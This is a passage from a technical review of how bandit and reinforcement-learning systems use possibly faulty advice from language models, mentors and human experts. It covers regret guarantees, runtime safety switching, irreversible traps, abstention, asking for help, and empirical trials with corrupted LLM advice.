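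When the advisor supplies only actions, the permitted distance from the baseline's proposal is a fixed fraction λ of the distance between the two proposals. If the baseline's dose is 50 mg, the advisor's is 90 mg and λ is 0.25, the patient receives 60 mg. This compromise can add regret at every step, so total regret can grow in proportion to T even if the baseline or the advisor is perfect. Li and colleagues prove that no value of λ avoids the trade-off between consistency and robustness. Their proof covers only this fixed-fraction method, and other ways of using action-only advice might do better.

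When the advisor also predicts the total remaining cost, the system can check those predictions as it goes. After each step it calculates

error = (cost just paid) + (new prediction) − (previous prediction)

If the advisor predicted a remaining cost of 10, the step cost 2 and the new prediction is 11, the error is 3. The permitted distance then becomes

(distance between the two actions) − (β/L) × (sum of all errors so far)

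and never drops below zero. Here β is a setting and L limits how steeply the predictions can change with the action. Suppose β/L is 5 mg per unit of error. An error total of 3 reduces the permitted distance from 40 mg to 25 mg, so the patient receives 75 mg, and at a total of 8 the patient receives the baseline's dose. Li and colleagues' theorem states that PROP then matches the best possible cost when the predictions are perfect, and comes close to the baseline's guarantee over a long run when they are not.

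The printed rule does not achieve this with every faulty advisor. Suppose the baseline's dose costs 1 per visit, the lowest possible, and the advisor's dose costs 2. The advisor correctly predicts a cost of 2 per visit for its own dose and wrongly predicts a higher cost for every other dose. Every prediction the system can check comes true, so the errors are zero and the system follows the advisor throughout, at twice the baseline's cost. The rule detects an advisor that underestimates the cost of its own advice, but not one that overestimates the cost of the alternatives. To detect the second kind of error, the system would have to follow the baseline sometimes and compare the results.

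PROP also requires a baseline that can recover from disturbances. If two runs start in slightly different states and both follow the baseline, the difference between them must shrink fast enough that its sum over all later steps stays below a fixed limit. A difference that halves at every step meets this condition because it sums to at most twice its original size, whereas the sum for a difference that never shrinks grows in proportion to T. A learner that is still exploring is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

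### Switching while recovery is still possible

Engineers have a more direct remedy, called runtime assurance. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system, while a simple, verified backup stands by. Before each command is carried out, a monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its backup controller can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The backup needs 2 metres to stop. Each of the advisor's commands lasts half a second, during which the robot covers 1 metre, so the monitor can allow another command only if the robot is at least 3 metres from the wall. At 3.2 metres it can allow one, because 2.2 metres will remain. At 2.9 metres it must switch to the backup, because another command would leave only 1.9 metres and the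 robot would hit the wall at about 0.45 metres per second. If a wet floor could reduce the braking to 0.8 metres per second every second, the backup would need 2.5 metres to stop, and the threshold would rise from 3 metres to 3.5.

The advisor's record doesn't matter here because past good commands don't shorten the stopping distance. A gate that waits for evidence of bad advice can switch too late, even if its fallback is good.

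Samani and Atkeson cite a mobile robot in which an LLM proposes velocity commands. Before the robot executes each command, a reachability check tests it by calculating which states the robot could end up in. They also suggest a limit, which the LLM cannot override, on how far any command can move the robot. They recommend an independently verified mechanism to block errors that are serious even when rare. Without one, they argue, adjusting reliance on the LLM can only keep the risk within a bound.

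A statistical learner can take the advisor's place behind the monitor and explore among the commands that pass the check, but it is not a suitable backup because nobody has verified what it will do in states it has not visited. The main difficulty is giving the monitor a reliable model of what the backup can do. A stopping distance is easy to calculate, but a clinic has no such formula for whether a patient will recover from a bad reaction to a new drug.

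The system could try to learn the boundary itself. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that learns to recognise and avoid states the system cannot leave on its own, and asks for help if it enters one. In continuous-control tests, it needed less data and fewer interventions than existing methods. They give the example of a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table. The robot can learn where the edge is by crossing it because a person can put the object back, but this doesn't work if the damage is permanent.

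### When the learner is more dangerous than the advisor

Suppose a chemical plant plans to make 10,000 batches in one reactor. The standard setting is safe and earns 0.9 per batch. A faster setting earns 1.0, but each batch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the reactor, which would end production. The plant earns 9,000 if it always uses the standard setting and only about 1,000 on average if it always uses the faster one.

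A UCB learner would settle on the faster setting. It counts an explosion as one batch with zero reward, so the setting's average is 0.999, well above 0.9. The learner is unlikely to correct this from experience in time, because there is a 61% chance that the first 500 fast batches will include no explosion.

Exploration is dangerous even if the faster setting looks worse. Suppose it earns only 0.8 per batch, with the same risk of an explosion. With the confidence intervals used so far, the learner would still try it for about 880 of the 10,000 batches, which gives it a nearly 60% chance of destroying the reactor. An advisor that mistakenly recommended the faster setting for 3% of batches would use it 300 times, with a 26% chance of an explosion. Falling back on the learner would therefore more than double the risk. A no-harm guarantee does not prevent this, because it only ensures that the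 system will do about as well as the learner, which is itself unsafe.

Collecting more data first does not solve the problem. The plant would need to run about 3,000 fast batches without an explosion to be 95% confident that the risk per batch is below one in a thousand. If the risk is exactly one in a thousand, the reactor has only a 5% chance of surviving that many batches.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains why no learner can solve this problem alone. In one world, action a earns 1 on every round, while action b leads to a trap, a state that earns 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. The system cannot tell the worlds apart before it acts, so every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of them.

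Most published guarantees for MDPs do not address irreversible actions. Some assume that the system restarts regularly or can get from any state to any other. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that others compare the system only with what was still possible after its own mistakes. By that measure, a system that has destroyed the reactor it controls incurs no further regret.

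Knowledge about what is safe therefore has to come from outside the learner's own trials. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) notes that some methods without outside help require the system to know a policy that is safe by some margin, restart periodically and observe the safety costs.

### Abstaining in unfamiliar cases

A system can also avoid permanent harm by doing nothing, if doing nothing is safe. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a system that already has a policy for familiar cases. On each round it can commit (follow the policy) or abstain, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to do well in one typical case, and a case's distance from that typical case measures how unfamiliar it is.

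They show that a single careless trial can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance, and the chance that a case is at least r away is 1/r. Half of all cases are then between 1 and 2 away, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. Each range is half as likely as the one before, but its losses are about twice as large, so each of the infinitely many ranges adds a similar amount to the expected loss. An algorithm that always tries committing on the first round, as standard bandit algorithms do, therefore has an infinite expected loss.

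Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a trusted region, a ball around the typical case with a radius of log T. It divides this region into small boxes and works as follows:

1. If a case lies outside the region, the system abstains.
2. If the case is in a box that the results have already shown to be harmful, the system abstains.
3. Otherwise it commits and adds the result to the box's average.

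A box counts as harmful when even the upper end of its confidence interval, plus an allowance for differences within the box, is below zero. For n features, and apart from constants and logarithms, regret is at most

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × (chance that a case lies outside the region)

The second term is the reward the system gives up by abstaining. For 10,000 rounds, the radius is about 9.2, so the system abstains in about 11% of cases in the example with infinite expected loss.

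The algorithm assumes that the reward changes gradually, by at most L per unit of distance. If L is 1, committing anywhere in the trusted region can lose little more than 9 in a single round. The algorithm treats losses of this size as bad but not catastrophic, and the limit on such losses grows with T. A reactor that becomes unstable just above a certain temperature violates the assumption. If that temperature were inside the trusted region, the system would keep committing there until the results showed harm, so it might detect the danger only after exceeding that temperature.

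This approach needs no mentor, and the policy the system commits to can come from a faulty advisor. The system never follows the advice outside the region, and within the region it learns from the results which boxes to avoid. But abstaining has to be safe, and it isn't when a car is in fast traffic or a patient needs treatment within the hour. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T if every case is far from the typical one.

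### Asking a mentor

If the system can't safely abstain, it can ask someone who knows what to do, whom Plaut and colleagues call a mentor. The mentor then demonstrates what it would do in the current state. The system starts with no information about the environment, never restarts and may never see the same state twice. It therefore needs a measure of how similar two states are, and assumes that what it learns in one state is a good guide to similar ones.

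The system asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar states and otherwise follows an ordinary learning algorithm that would do well if no mistake were permanent. Plaut and colleagues prove that the number of questions and the regret both grow more slowly than T, so the system gradually becomes self-sufficient. They divide the regret into losses from choosing different actions and losses from ending up in different states. They then show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

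The regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With ten dimensions, a run 100 times as long lowers the bound on average regret by only 19%. The method is therefore much more useful when a few measurements are enough to tell whether a situation is familiar.

Instead of asking for a demonstration, Kosoy's system delegates some rounds to the advisor, who acts in its place. The system starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and works out the best action under that hypothesis. It delegates if at least one other hypothesis it has not discarded implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. Otherwise, it takes the action itself. In both cases, it then updates its beliefs from what it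 observes.

Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and that in every state it takes a best long-term action with a probability greater than ε. The advisor can otherwise be poor. In a bandit problem, which has no traps, an advisor that picks actions at random can qualify. The system can therefore do much better than its advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their system will do nearly as well as the mentor.

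Kosoy measures time by an effective horizon, the number of rounds that matter when later rewards count for less. Regret grows with the ¾ power of this horizon, and the number of delegations grows with the ¼ power. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. But the constants are large. With 100 hypotheses, one factor in the regret bound is already 1,000, which makes the bound useless at that horizon.

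### If the mentor is the faulty advisor

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee still holds with a bad mentor, but it offers little protection because it measures regret against the mentor. If the clinic's mentor always recommends treatment A, the system can learn to give A to everyone, which loses 2,000 recoveries but counts as zero regret. If the plant's mentor recommends the faster setting in unfamiliar conditions, asking for help leads the system into the danger it was trying to avoid.

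A faulty advisor can do more damage in Kosoy's system, because the system treats the advisor's actions as evidence of what is safe. Suppose the advisor uses the faster setting once by mistake and the reactor survives, as it does 999 times in 1,000. Every hypothesis on the system's list assumes a sane advisor, so this observation rules out all the hypotheses in which the faster setting is a trap. If the setting also looks more productive, the system can start using it for every batch, which will almost certainly destroy the reactor within 10,000 batches.

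An advisor that never takes the best action also violates Kosoy's conditions, but this failure is less dangerous because the system loses reward without entering a trap. It may keep delegating or settle for a less productive action.

Using the same language model as both advisor and mentor is therefore a mistake, because the model is likely to repeat its errors. The mentor has to be right about what cannot be undone, though in Kosoy's system it can be mediocre at almost everything else. The plant could test whether the mentor is right about this by checking its answers without carrying them out. As with the fast batches, the plant would need about 3,000 answers in a row without a dangerous one. The test cases would also have to resemble the unfamiliar situations in which the system will ask for help, which are the hardest to collect in advance.

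## What changes when the advisor is a person?

The clinic can get a language model's advice on all 10,000 of its patients, but a senior doctor doesn't have time to review them all. A system with a human advisor therefore has to learn more from each answer and ask fewer questions over time.

The form of the question also affects how easily a person can answer it. Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024) note in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* that experts often struggle to name the best candidate or put their knowledge into numbers. They usually find it easier to compare two candidates or to say whether one is worth trying.

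People can also know things that the system doesn't. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that doctors pick up cues from how a patient looks and sounds, and these cues rarely reach the records. But people's accuracy varies with tiredness and mood. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, cite a finding that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by a university football team. Accuracy also depends on whether people can make good use of what the system shows them, which is the subject of *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025). Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024), in *Looping in the Human*, criticise many earlier systems for assuming that the user's knowledge was free of errors.

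### Learning from an expert's choices

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same gate as LIBRA, with a human expert in place of the LLM. Whenever the interval for the learner's proposal is at least Δ wide, the system asks the expert and carries out the expert's choice.

LIBRA learns only from the result of the treatment, whereas MixUCB also treats the expert's choice as evidence. It assumes that the expert picks action a with a probability proportional to

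e^(α × mean reward of a)

An expert with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large α almost always picks the best action. With α = 10, the expert would pick the clinic's treatment B for 88% of patients. Given α, the learner can calculate from that 88% that the treatments differ by about 0.2, without any data on recoveries.

MixUCB keeps one set of reward functions that fit the observed results and another that fit the expert's choices. Its intervals cover only the functions in both sets. Su and colleagues recognise the trap in LIBRA's rule, and note that without learning from the choices, the system might keep asking forever. They prove that the number of questions is at most

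10βd/Δ²

where d is the number of features and β grows like d log T. With d = 2 and Δ = 0.2, this is 500 questions if β is 1, but about 9,200 if β is d log T.

They also conclude that the system doesn't need to see the results of the expert's choices. That doesn't follow from their model, because the choices depend only on differences between rewards. If an expert picks B 88% of the time, the success rates could equally well be 50% and 70% or 10% and 30%. The gate depends on the width of a single treatment's interval, which choices alone can't narrow. The clinic could avoid this problem by recording the outcomes of the expert's patients, or by basing the gate on uncertainty about the difference between the treatments. The system did stop asking the expert in the experiments, but it used simplified intervals that narrow with every recorded choice.

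Apart from constants, MixUCB's regret bound is no worse than LinUCB's if the expert loses at most d/√T per question on average. In the clinic that limit is 0.02, so the expert can be wrong for at most 10% of patients. Over a million patients, the limit falls to 1%. The paper's formula underestimates the expert's loss because it doesn't account for experts making more mistakes when the options are close. With α = 10, it gives a loss of at most 0.0006 per patient in the clinic, but the true loss is 0.024.

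The model also excludes experts who are worse than random. If the expert always names A, the expert's choices fit only reward functions in which A is better, and the learner can settle on A permanently. MixUCB therefore does not guarantee that consulting the expert will do no harm.

Su and colleagues tested three versions over about 300 rounds. In the first, the system saw only the expert's choice. In the second, it also saw the result, and in the third, the expert estimated the reward of every action. In a synthetic test with a noisy expert (α = 1), the first two versions earned less reward than LinUCB, mainly because the expert's own choices were poor, while the third, which had accurate estimates, earned more. The first version stopped consulting the expert after about 100 rounds, and the others stopped within 30.

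MixUCB did better on real data, which covered a robot picking up food, heart disease diagnosis and medical images. But LinUCB was a weak baseline there because its linear model fitted the rewards badly. The expert always gave the right answer in both medical tests, so only the robot test shows how MixUCB performs on real data with a noisy expert.

### Asking for a yes or no

In Xu and colleagues' system, COBOL, the expert accepts or rejects one proposed experiment at a time. In their battery study, each answer took between a few seconds and several minutes, while making and testing a prototype cell takes at least a week.

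COBOL learns a model of the expert alongside its model of the experiment. It assumes that the expert rejects setting x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))), where g is an unknown smooth function, and it calculates an interval for g from past answers. Xu and colleagues minimise a cost. Rewritten for maximising a reward, each round works as follows:

1. The learner proposes the setting with the highest U(x).
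2. The system also finds an expert-guided candidate, the setting with the highest value of U(x) − λ × (lower end of g(x)).
3. The candidate goes forward only if its upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end of any setting, and the learner's proposal has an interval at most η times as wide as the candidate's. Otherwise the system carries out the learner's proposal.
4. If the interval for g at the candidate is wider than a set threshold, the system asks the expert. A rejection sends it back to step 1. If the expert accepts, or the system can already predict the answer, it runs the experiment.

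The weight λ rises when the expert seems likely to reject the candidate and falls otherwise, so it doesn't measure whether the expert is right. Results affect the expert's influence through step 3. As data accumulate, the upper ends of the intervals for poor settings fall below the highest lower end, and the expert can no longer steer the system towards those settings.

Step 3 also provides the no-harm guarantee. When the candidate passes, the loss is at most the width of the proposal's interval plus the width of the candidate's, and therefore at most

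(1 + η) × W(candidate)

The system tries the candidate, which narrows the candidate's interval, as in the proof for LLINBO-Justify. Regret grows no faster than the learner's usual bound, even with a hostile expert.

The guarantee still allows large losses. Suppose the clinic uses this gate with η = 3, Xu and colleagues' recommended value, and an expert who always steers it towards A. The second condition in step 3 allows nine patients on A for each one on B. This can continue until A's upper end falls below B's lower end, which takes about 8,200 patients and loses about 1,470 recoveries. With η = 1, the loss is about 370.

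The handover guarantee limits the number of questions over T rounds. The limit grows like (log T)³ if g is linear, and like (log T)^(3(d+1)) if g is a common type of smooth function with d settings. For 10,000 rounds, (log T)³ is about 780, but with four settings the second expression is far larger than the number of rounds. In a test with four settings, the number of questions still levelled off.

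That test used simulated experts whose answers ranged from informative to deliberately misleading. Good answers sped up the search, and COBOL did about as well as the learner alone when the answers were random or misleading.

Xu and colleagues also worked with four battery researchers on four electrolyte design problems. On the two more familiar problems, COBOL beat every other method. On the two that involved new kinds of material, the researchers' choices were worse than random. Two methods that relied heavily on those choices did badly, while COBOL did as well as the learner without advice. The researchers had labelled 50 random points per problem in advance, and the advice came from a model fitted to those labels. The trial therefore doesn't show how COBOL performs when people get tired or change their minds.

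COBOL stops querying the expert once it can predict the expert's answers, whether or not those answers are right. Its model of the expert uses only the recorded settings, so after the model replaces the expert, it can't account for anything else the expert would have noticed about a particular case.

### When the person makes the decision

In many fields, regulations and ethical principles leave the final decision to a person even if the algorithm is more accurate. The person then has to learn when to rely on the AI. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study how quickly a person can learn this for yes-or-no decisions.

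Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. Before seeing the AI's estimate, the doctor has a confidence h that the patient would benefit, and the AI has a confidence b. If every combination of h and b needs its own rule, the worst-case regret of any learner is at least of order

√(|H| × |B| × T)

where |H| and |B| are the numbers of possible confidence levels.

The problem is easier if the two confidences are aligned, meaning that the chance of benefit never falls when either confidence rises. The best policy then has one threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of the doctor's. The threshold might be 60% when the doctor doubts that a patient would benefit and only 10% when the doctor is fairly sure.

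The algorithm learns these thresholds from past cases. Once the truth about a case is known, it can calculate what every threshold would have earned. For a new patient, it uses the threshold with the best record among cases where the doctor was equally confident. Its regret is at most of order

√(|H| × T × log T)

With four human levels, 100 AI levels and 10,000 decisions, the first formula gives 2,000 and the second about 610, ignoring constants. With only ten AI levels, the first gives about 630, so the second has almost no advantage.

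Good calibration does not guarantee alignment. Suppose half the patients at each AI level are ones the doctor doubts would benefit:

| AI's confidence | Benefit if the doctor is doubtful | Benefit if the doctor is confident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 70% | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated on average, but in the doubtful group, treatment is more often the right choice when the AI's confidence is low than when it is high. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the doctor should treat this group only when the AI's confidence is low, and would then be right 60% of the time. No rule of the form "treat if the AI's confidence is above b" is right more than 50% of the time.

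Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from two studies, a card game with 703 participants and a set of four judgement tasks with 471. Alignment was imperfect in both, but learning thresholds led to lower regret than learning each combination separately in every case except guessing people's incomes from census data, where the chance of a positive answer did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. These tests replayed recorded answers through the algorithm, so they show how fast learning could be, and real people may learn more slowly.

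The method also requires that the correct answer become known later whatever the doctor decides, as when a lab culture shows whether an antibiotic was the right one. The clinic's recoveries don't meet this condition.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a person suggests a set of possible answers and the AI edits it, using one threshold for removing suggestions and another for adding new answers. An online version adjusts a threshold after each case. If the user allows the AI to drop 5% of the right answers that the person suggested, each such mistake moves the removal threshold 19 times as far toward keeping suggestions as each success moves it toward removing them. The adjustment doesn't assume that people behave consistently, which matters because they may change their suggestions once they learn what the AI is good at. *Multi-Round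 Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends such limits on errors to longer exchanges. In a study with crowdsourced participants, tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways.

### Overruling someone who knows more

Suppose that 1,000 of the clinic's 10,000 patients have an unrecorded problem that lowers B's success rate to 20%. B works for 75% of the other patients, so its average is still about 70%. A works for half the patients in each group. A system that always gives B therefore has 300 fewer recoveries than one that gives A to those 1,000 patients and B to everyone else. A doctor who talks to the patients spots all 1,000 and recommends A for them, but also recommends A for some patients who would do better on B.

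The best decision uses both the records and what the person knows, as in the model of McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*. The system can't see what the doctor knows, but it can record the doctor's recommendation as one more feature of the patient. It can then compare the two treatments among patients for whom the doctor recommends A:

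| Patients given A needlessly | B's success rate when the doctor recommends A | A's success rate | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 46% | 50% | Follow the doctor |
| 2,700 | 60% | 50% | Overrule the doctor |

The doctor has the same private information in both rows, so private information alone does not make the advice worth following. Finding out which row applies means giving some patients B against the doctor's advice. By the earlier formula for one planned check, this takes about 850 patients on each treatment in the second row and about 5,600 in the first, which is more than the doctor would flag in the whole run.

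The clinic can first check past records for signs that its doctors know something the records leave out. Alur and colleagues' test pairs patients whose records are identical and randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors know nothing beyond the records, swapping should not make their decisions worse on average. The test repeats the random swapping many times and counts how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

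They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score offered an alternative:

| Rule | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients needing admission who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

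The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. But among 1,000 pairs with identical scoring data, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. The doctors therefore knew something that the score's nine inputs did not contain. This knowledge made a difference in fewer than 5% of pairs, and comparing overall accuracy would not have revealed it.

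The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is false when the decision is a treatment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies a similar test to college advisors and finds five types of intervention that may reflect private information. According to the paper, passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to prove expertise. An intervention that changes students' results can produce the same pattern even if the advisor chose the students at random.

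Overruling people can also deprive the system of useful information. Laurendeau and colleagues point out that people have little reason to state their preferred treatment, or even to think about it, if an algorithm will decide anyway. Their answers may become less reliable after the algorithm has repeatedly overruled them.

Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose following the person at first and switching to the algorithm once, when the switch is expected to help that patient most. The algorithm then uses the person's earlier choices as evidence. Always following the person and always following the algorithm are both special cases of this approach, so the best rule of this kind is at least as good as either. A rule estimated from limited data may still switch at the wrong time.

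Estimating it requires records of what the person would have chosen, which conventional trials don't keep. The back-pain trial that Laurendeau and colleagues use as an example randomised treatment for 630 patients but did not record what their doctors would have recommended. A clinic that may later want to overrule its doctors should start recording their intended choices while the doctors still decide the treatment.

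## What have trials with real language models found?

Most of the losses calculated so far come from a simplified clinic, but researchers have also tested such systems with real language models as advisors, nearly always on simulated or recorded results. Advice helped on many tasks, mainly early in a run. The systems often recovered from bad advice, though not always before the run ended. There is much less evidence that using a gate to time requests for advice improves on a simple rule of asking early and then stopping.

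### Gains from uncorrupted advice

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* tested its gate in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where a character follows written instructions, such as going to a red ball. The advisor was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which chose one of seven moves whenever the gate called it. Each run lasted 60 episodes of up to 64 steps, and the researchers repeated it 20 times on each of two tasks. The table gives the average return, where higher is better, and the number of calls to the smaller advisor per run.

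| Who decided | GoToObj return | Calls | GoToLocal return | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Advisor at every step | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Gate that asks when the learner is uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Gate that estimates the value of asking | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| The same gate with a calibrated margin for error | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

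Always following the advisor did worse than ignoring it, because its mistakes kept overriding a learner that was improving. The calibrated gate made over 97% fewer calls and raised the return on GoToObj by 0.029 (95% confidence interval ±0.016). The larger advisor produced almost the same gain, 0.030. Neither advisor helped on GoToLocal. Across both tasks, the gain from the smaller advisor was 0.011 ± 0.015, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

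Cao and colleagues tested LIBRA on 500 simulated decisions about blood pressure treatment rather than on real patients. The simulation used two linear models, one fitted to the records of 114 patients on a beta-blocker and the other to the records of 63 patients on a combination of three drugs. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended one of the two treatments, along with changes in diet and physical activity. At the next visit, average blood pressure was 51.1 mmHg below a reference level of 170 under LIBRA, compared with 48.3 below under the learner alone and 45.8 below under the LLM alone.

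The LLM did worst of the three mainly because the changes it recommended to patients were too small. The combined change in diet and activity could be as large as 3 standard deviations. On average, the LLM recommended changes of 0.8 standard deviations in diet and 1.1 in activity, which lower blood pressure by 2.2 to 2.9 mmHg in the simulation, depending on the drug. The best permitted change lowers it by 6.5 to 7.2 mmHg. LIBRA learned to recommend a change of about 2.5 standard deviations in diet, which affects blood pressure much more than activity does in the fitted models.

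Many real patients would find the LLM's plan easier to follow than LIBRA's, but in the main simulation every patient complied fully. When Cao and colleagues simulated patients who departed from the plan, LIBRA still had the lowest regret. However, their simulation is linear, as LIBRA's learner assumes, so it favours the learner over the LLM.

These figures also imply an advice error η of about 4 mmHg or more, but Cao and colleagues set the threshold Δ to 1. Their claim that LIBRA does no worse than its learner requires Δ to be at least η, so the good result in this study doesn't confirm it.

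Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the advisor for LLINBO's three gates. They tested the gates on six standard test functions and a set of machine-learning tuning tasks, with 15 to 60 trials per run and ten runs per method. LLM-only methods often stopped improving after a good start. The gated versions also started well and kept improving, although their lead over ordinary Bayesian optimisation shrank as data accumulated. Part of that lead may come from the starting points, because in the main comparison the methods with an LLM started from settings it had suggested, while ordinary optimisation started from random ones.

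Chang and colleagues also tried LLINBO-Transient, the gate with a fixed handover schedule, on a real 3D printer to reduce the thin strands of plastic that can form between parts of an object. By the tenth print, LLINBO-Transient had almost eliminated the strands. Ordinary optimisation was improving but still behind, and two LLM-only methods showed no downward trend. Each print took several hours, so the researchers ran each method only once, and luck could explain the ranking.

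Giroux and colleagues tested HAPBO on 40 tuning tasks for machine-learning models, with Qwen3.5-122B describing the good settings in advance. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best setting found and the best available.

| Type of model tuned | HAPBO | Same optimiser without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.15 | 2.43 |
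| XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| Support vector machine | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.92 |

HAPBO had the best average of the seven methods in the main comparison. BORA, which consults the LLM during the search, averaged 0.48. But about 70% of HAPBO's improvement over the optimiser without advice came from one of the five model types, random forests, and advice made no useful difference for two others.

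The LLM's knowledge was also insufficient for a specialised task. Giroux and colleagues used recordings from rats to simulate a search for the best place to stimulate the brain. The LLM's own beliefs did not improve on a search without advice. When an expert added a single sentence, HAPBO needed fewer than half the trials to match the final result of the search without advice.

### Corrupted preferences

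An advisor can also supply practice data before the learner starts. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, tested this with three surveys in which American adults chose between vaccines, immigrants or holiday destinations. An LLM answered the same kind of questions for simulated respondents. LinUCB trained on up to 10,000 of these answers and then predicted the real respondents' choices.

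The researchers reversed a share of the LLM's answers to find out how much error the learner could tolerate. The table shows the resulting change in regret on the vaccine survey with GPT-4o, relative to a learner that had no practice data. Negative figures mean the advice helped.

| Answers reversed | Change with 1,000 answers | Change with 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.8% | −11.5% |
| 10% | −6.5% | −10.4% |
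| 20% | −5.1% | −9.5% |
| 30% | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| 40% | −2.2% | −3.0% |
| 50% | +3.9% | +7.8% |
| 60% | +4.8% | +21.5% |
| 70% | +7.9% | +32.4% |

On the vaccine survey, advice was still useful with 30% of the answers reversed, had little value at 40%, and did harm at 50% and above. On the immigration survey, advice had almost no effect even with no answers reversed. With 30% of 10,000 answers reversed, all four LLMs tested gave higher average regret than no advice.

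Bayley and colleagues also replaced some answers with random ones, and the learner never did clearly worse than it did without advice. They conclude that random errors are relatively harmless, but this test is milder than the other. With two options, a random replacement matches the original answer half the time. Replacing 70% of the answers, the most they tried, therefore reverses only about 35% of them, and the learner can tolerate that many reversals on the vaccine survey.

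Some advice increased regret even when no errors had been added to it. On the travel survey, using Qwen 3's answers increased regret by 1.4% with 1,000 answers, 2.4% with 3,000 and 2.5% with 10,000. The 2.5% increase is just within the range that chance could explain. The harm was small, but collecting more answers from the same model did not remove it.

### Why a bad start lasts

Bayley and colleagues explain these results with one quantity, the prior error:

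B₀ = √((θ₀ − θ\*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ\*))

Here θ₀ is the list of weights the learner estimated from the LLM's answers, and θ\* is the list that best describes real people. A₀ is the matrix in which LinUCB accumulates the features of the cases it has seen. The regret bound is proportional to β + B₀, where β is the usual allowance for random noise.

With a single feature that always equals 1, A₀ is roughly the number of answers n, and the formula becomes

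B₀ = √n × |θ₀ − θ\*|

If the estimated weight is wrong by 0.1, B₀ is about 3.2 with 1,000 answers and 10 with 10,000. The same error does more damage when more answers support it, because the learner's uncertainty is lower and it needs more real results to correct the error.

Random errors tend to cancel out, so their effect on the estimated weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and B₀ stays about the same as n grows. But a systematic difference between the LLM's preferences and people's does not shrink, so B₀ grows with √n. This fits the vaccine results, in which 10,000 answers helped more than 1,000 when the advice was good and did more harm when it was bad.

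Reversing answers creates a systematic error. If a share y of simulated respondents prefers a vaccine and the researchers reverse a share p of all answers, the expected share becomes

(1 − 2p)y + p

If 70% of the original answers favour one vaccine (y = 70%), reversing 30% of the answers (p = 30%) lowers its share to 58%, so it is still the favourite. At p = 50%, its share is 50% whatever people prefer, and at p = 70% it is 42%, so the other vaccine appears to be the favourite. At p = 50%, the answers contain no information, but the learner still counts them as thousands of observations showing that the vaccines' features don't matter.

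Bayley and colleagues predict that advice will help if B₀ is smaller than the equivalent figure for a learner that starts with all weights at zero. This condition is much too strict to predict the thresholds in the table. In the single-feature case, their approximation for reversed answers gives B₀ ≈ 2p√n × |θ\*|, while the figure without advice is |θ\*|. With 10,000 answers, the condition therefore holds only if fewer than 0.5% are reversed, but advice on vaccines still helped when 30% were. The condition compares upper bounds on regret, and actual regret can be far below both.

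The prior error was more useful for comparing advisors. In each of the three surveys, the four LLMs ranked in the same order by estimated B₀ as by how much they reduced regret with 10,000 answers. For vaccines, B₀ ranged from 44 for GPT-4o to 62 for Qwen 3. A designer could not use a fixed cutoff, though, because an LLM with an error of 62 produced a 7% improvement on vaccines, while one with an error of 29 produced a loss on travel. Bayley and colleagues also estimated θ\* from the real survey answers, which a new system would not have without first running a pilot with real people.

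### Whether the fallback limited the harm

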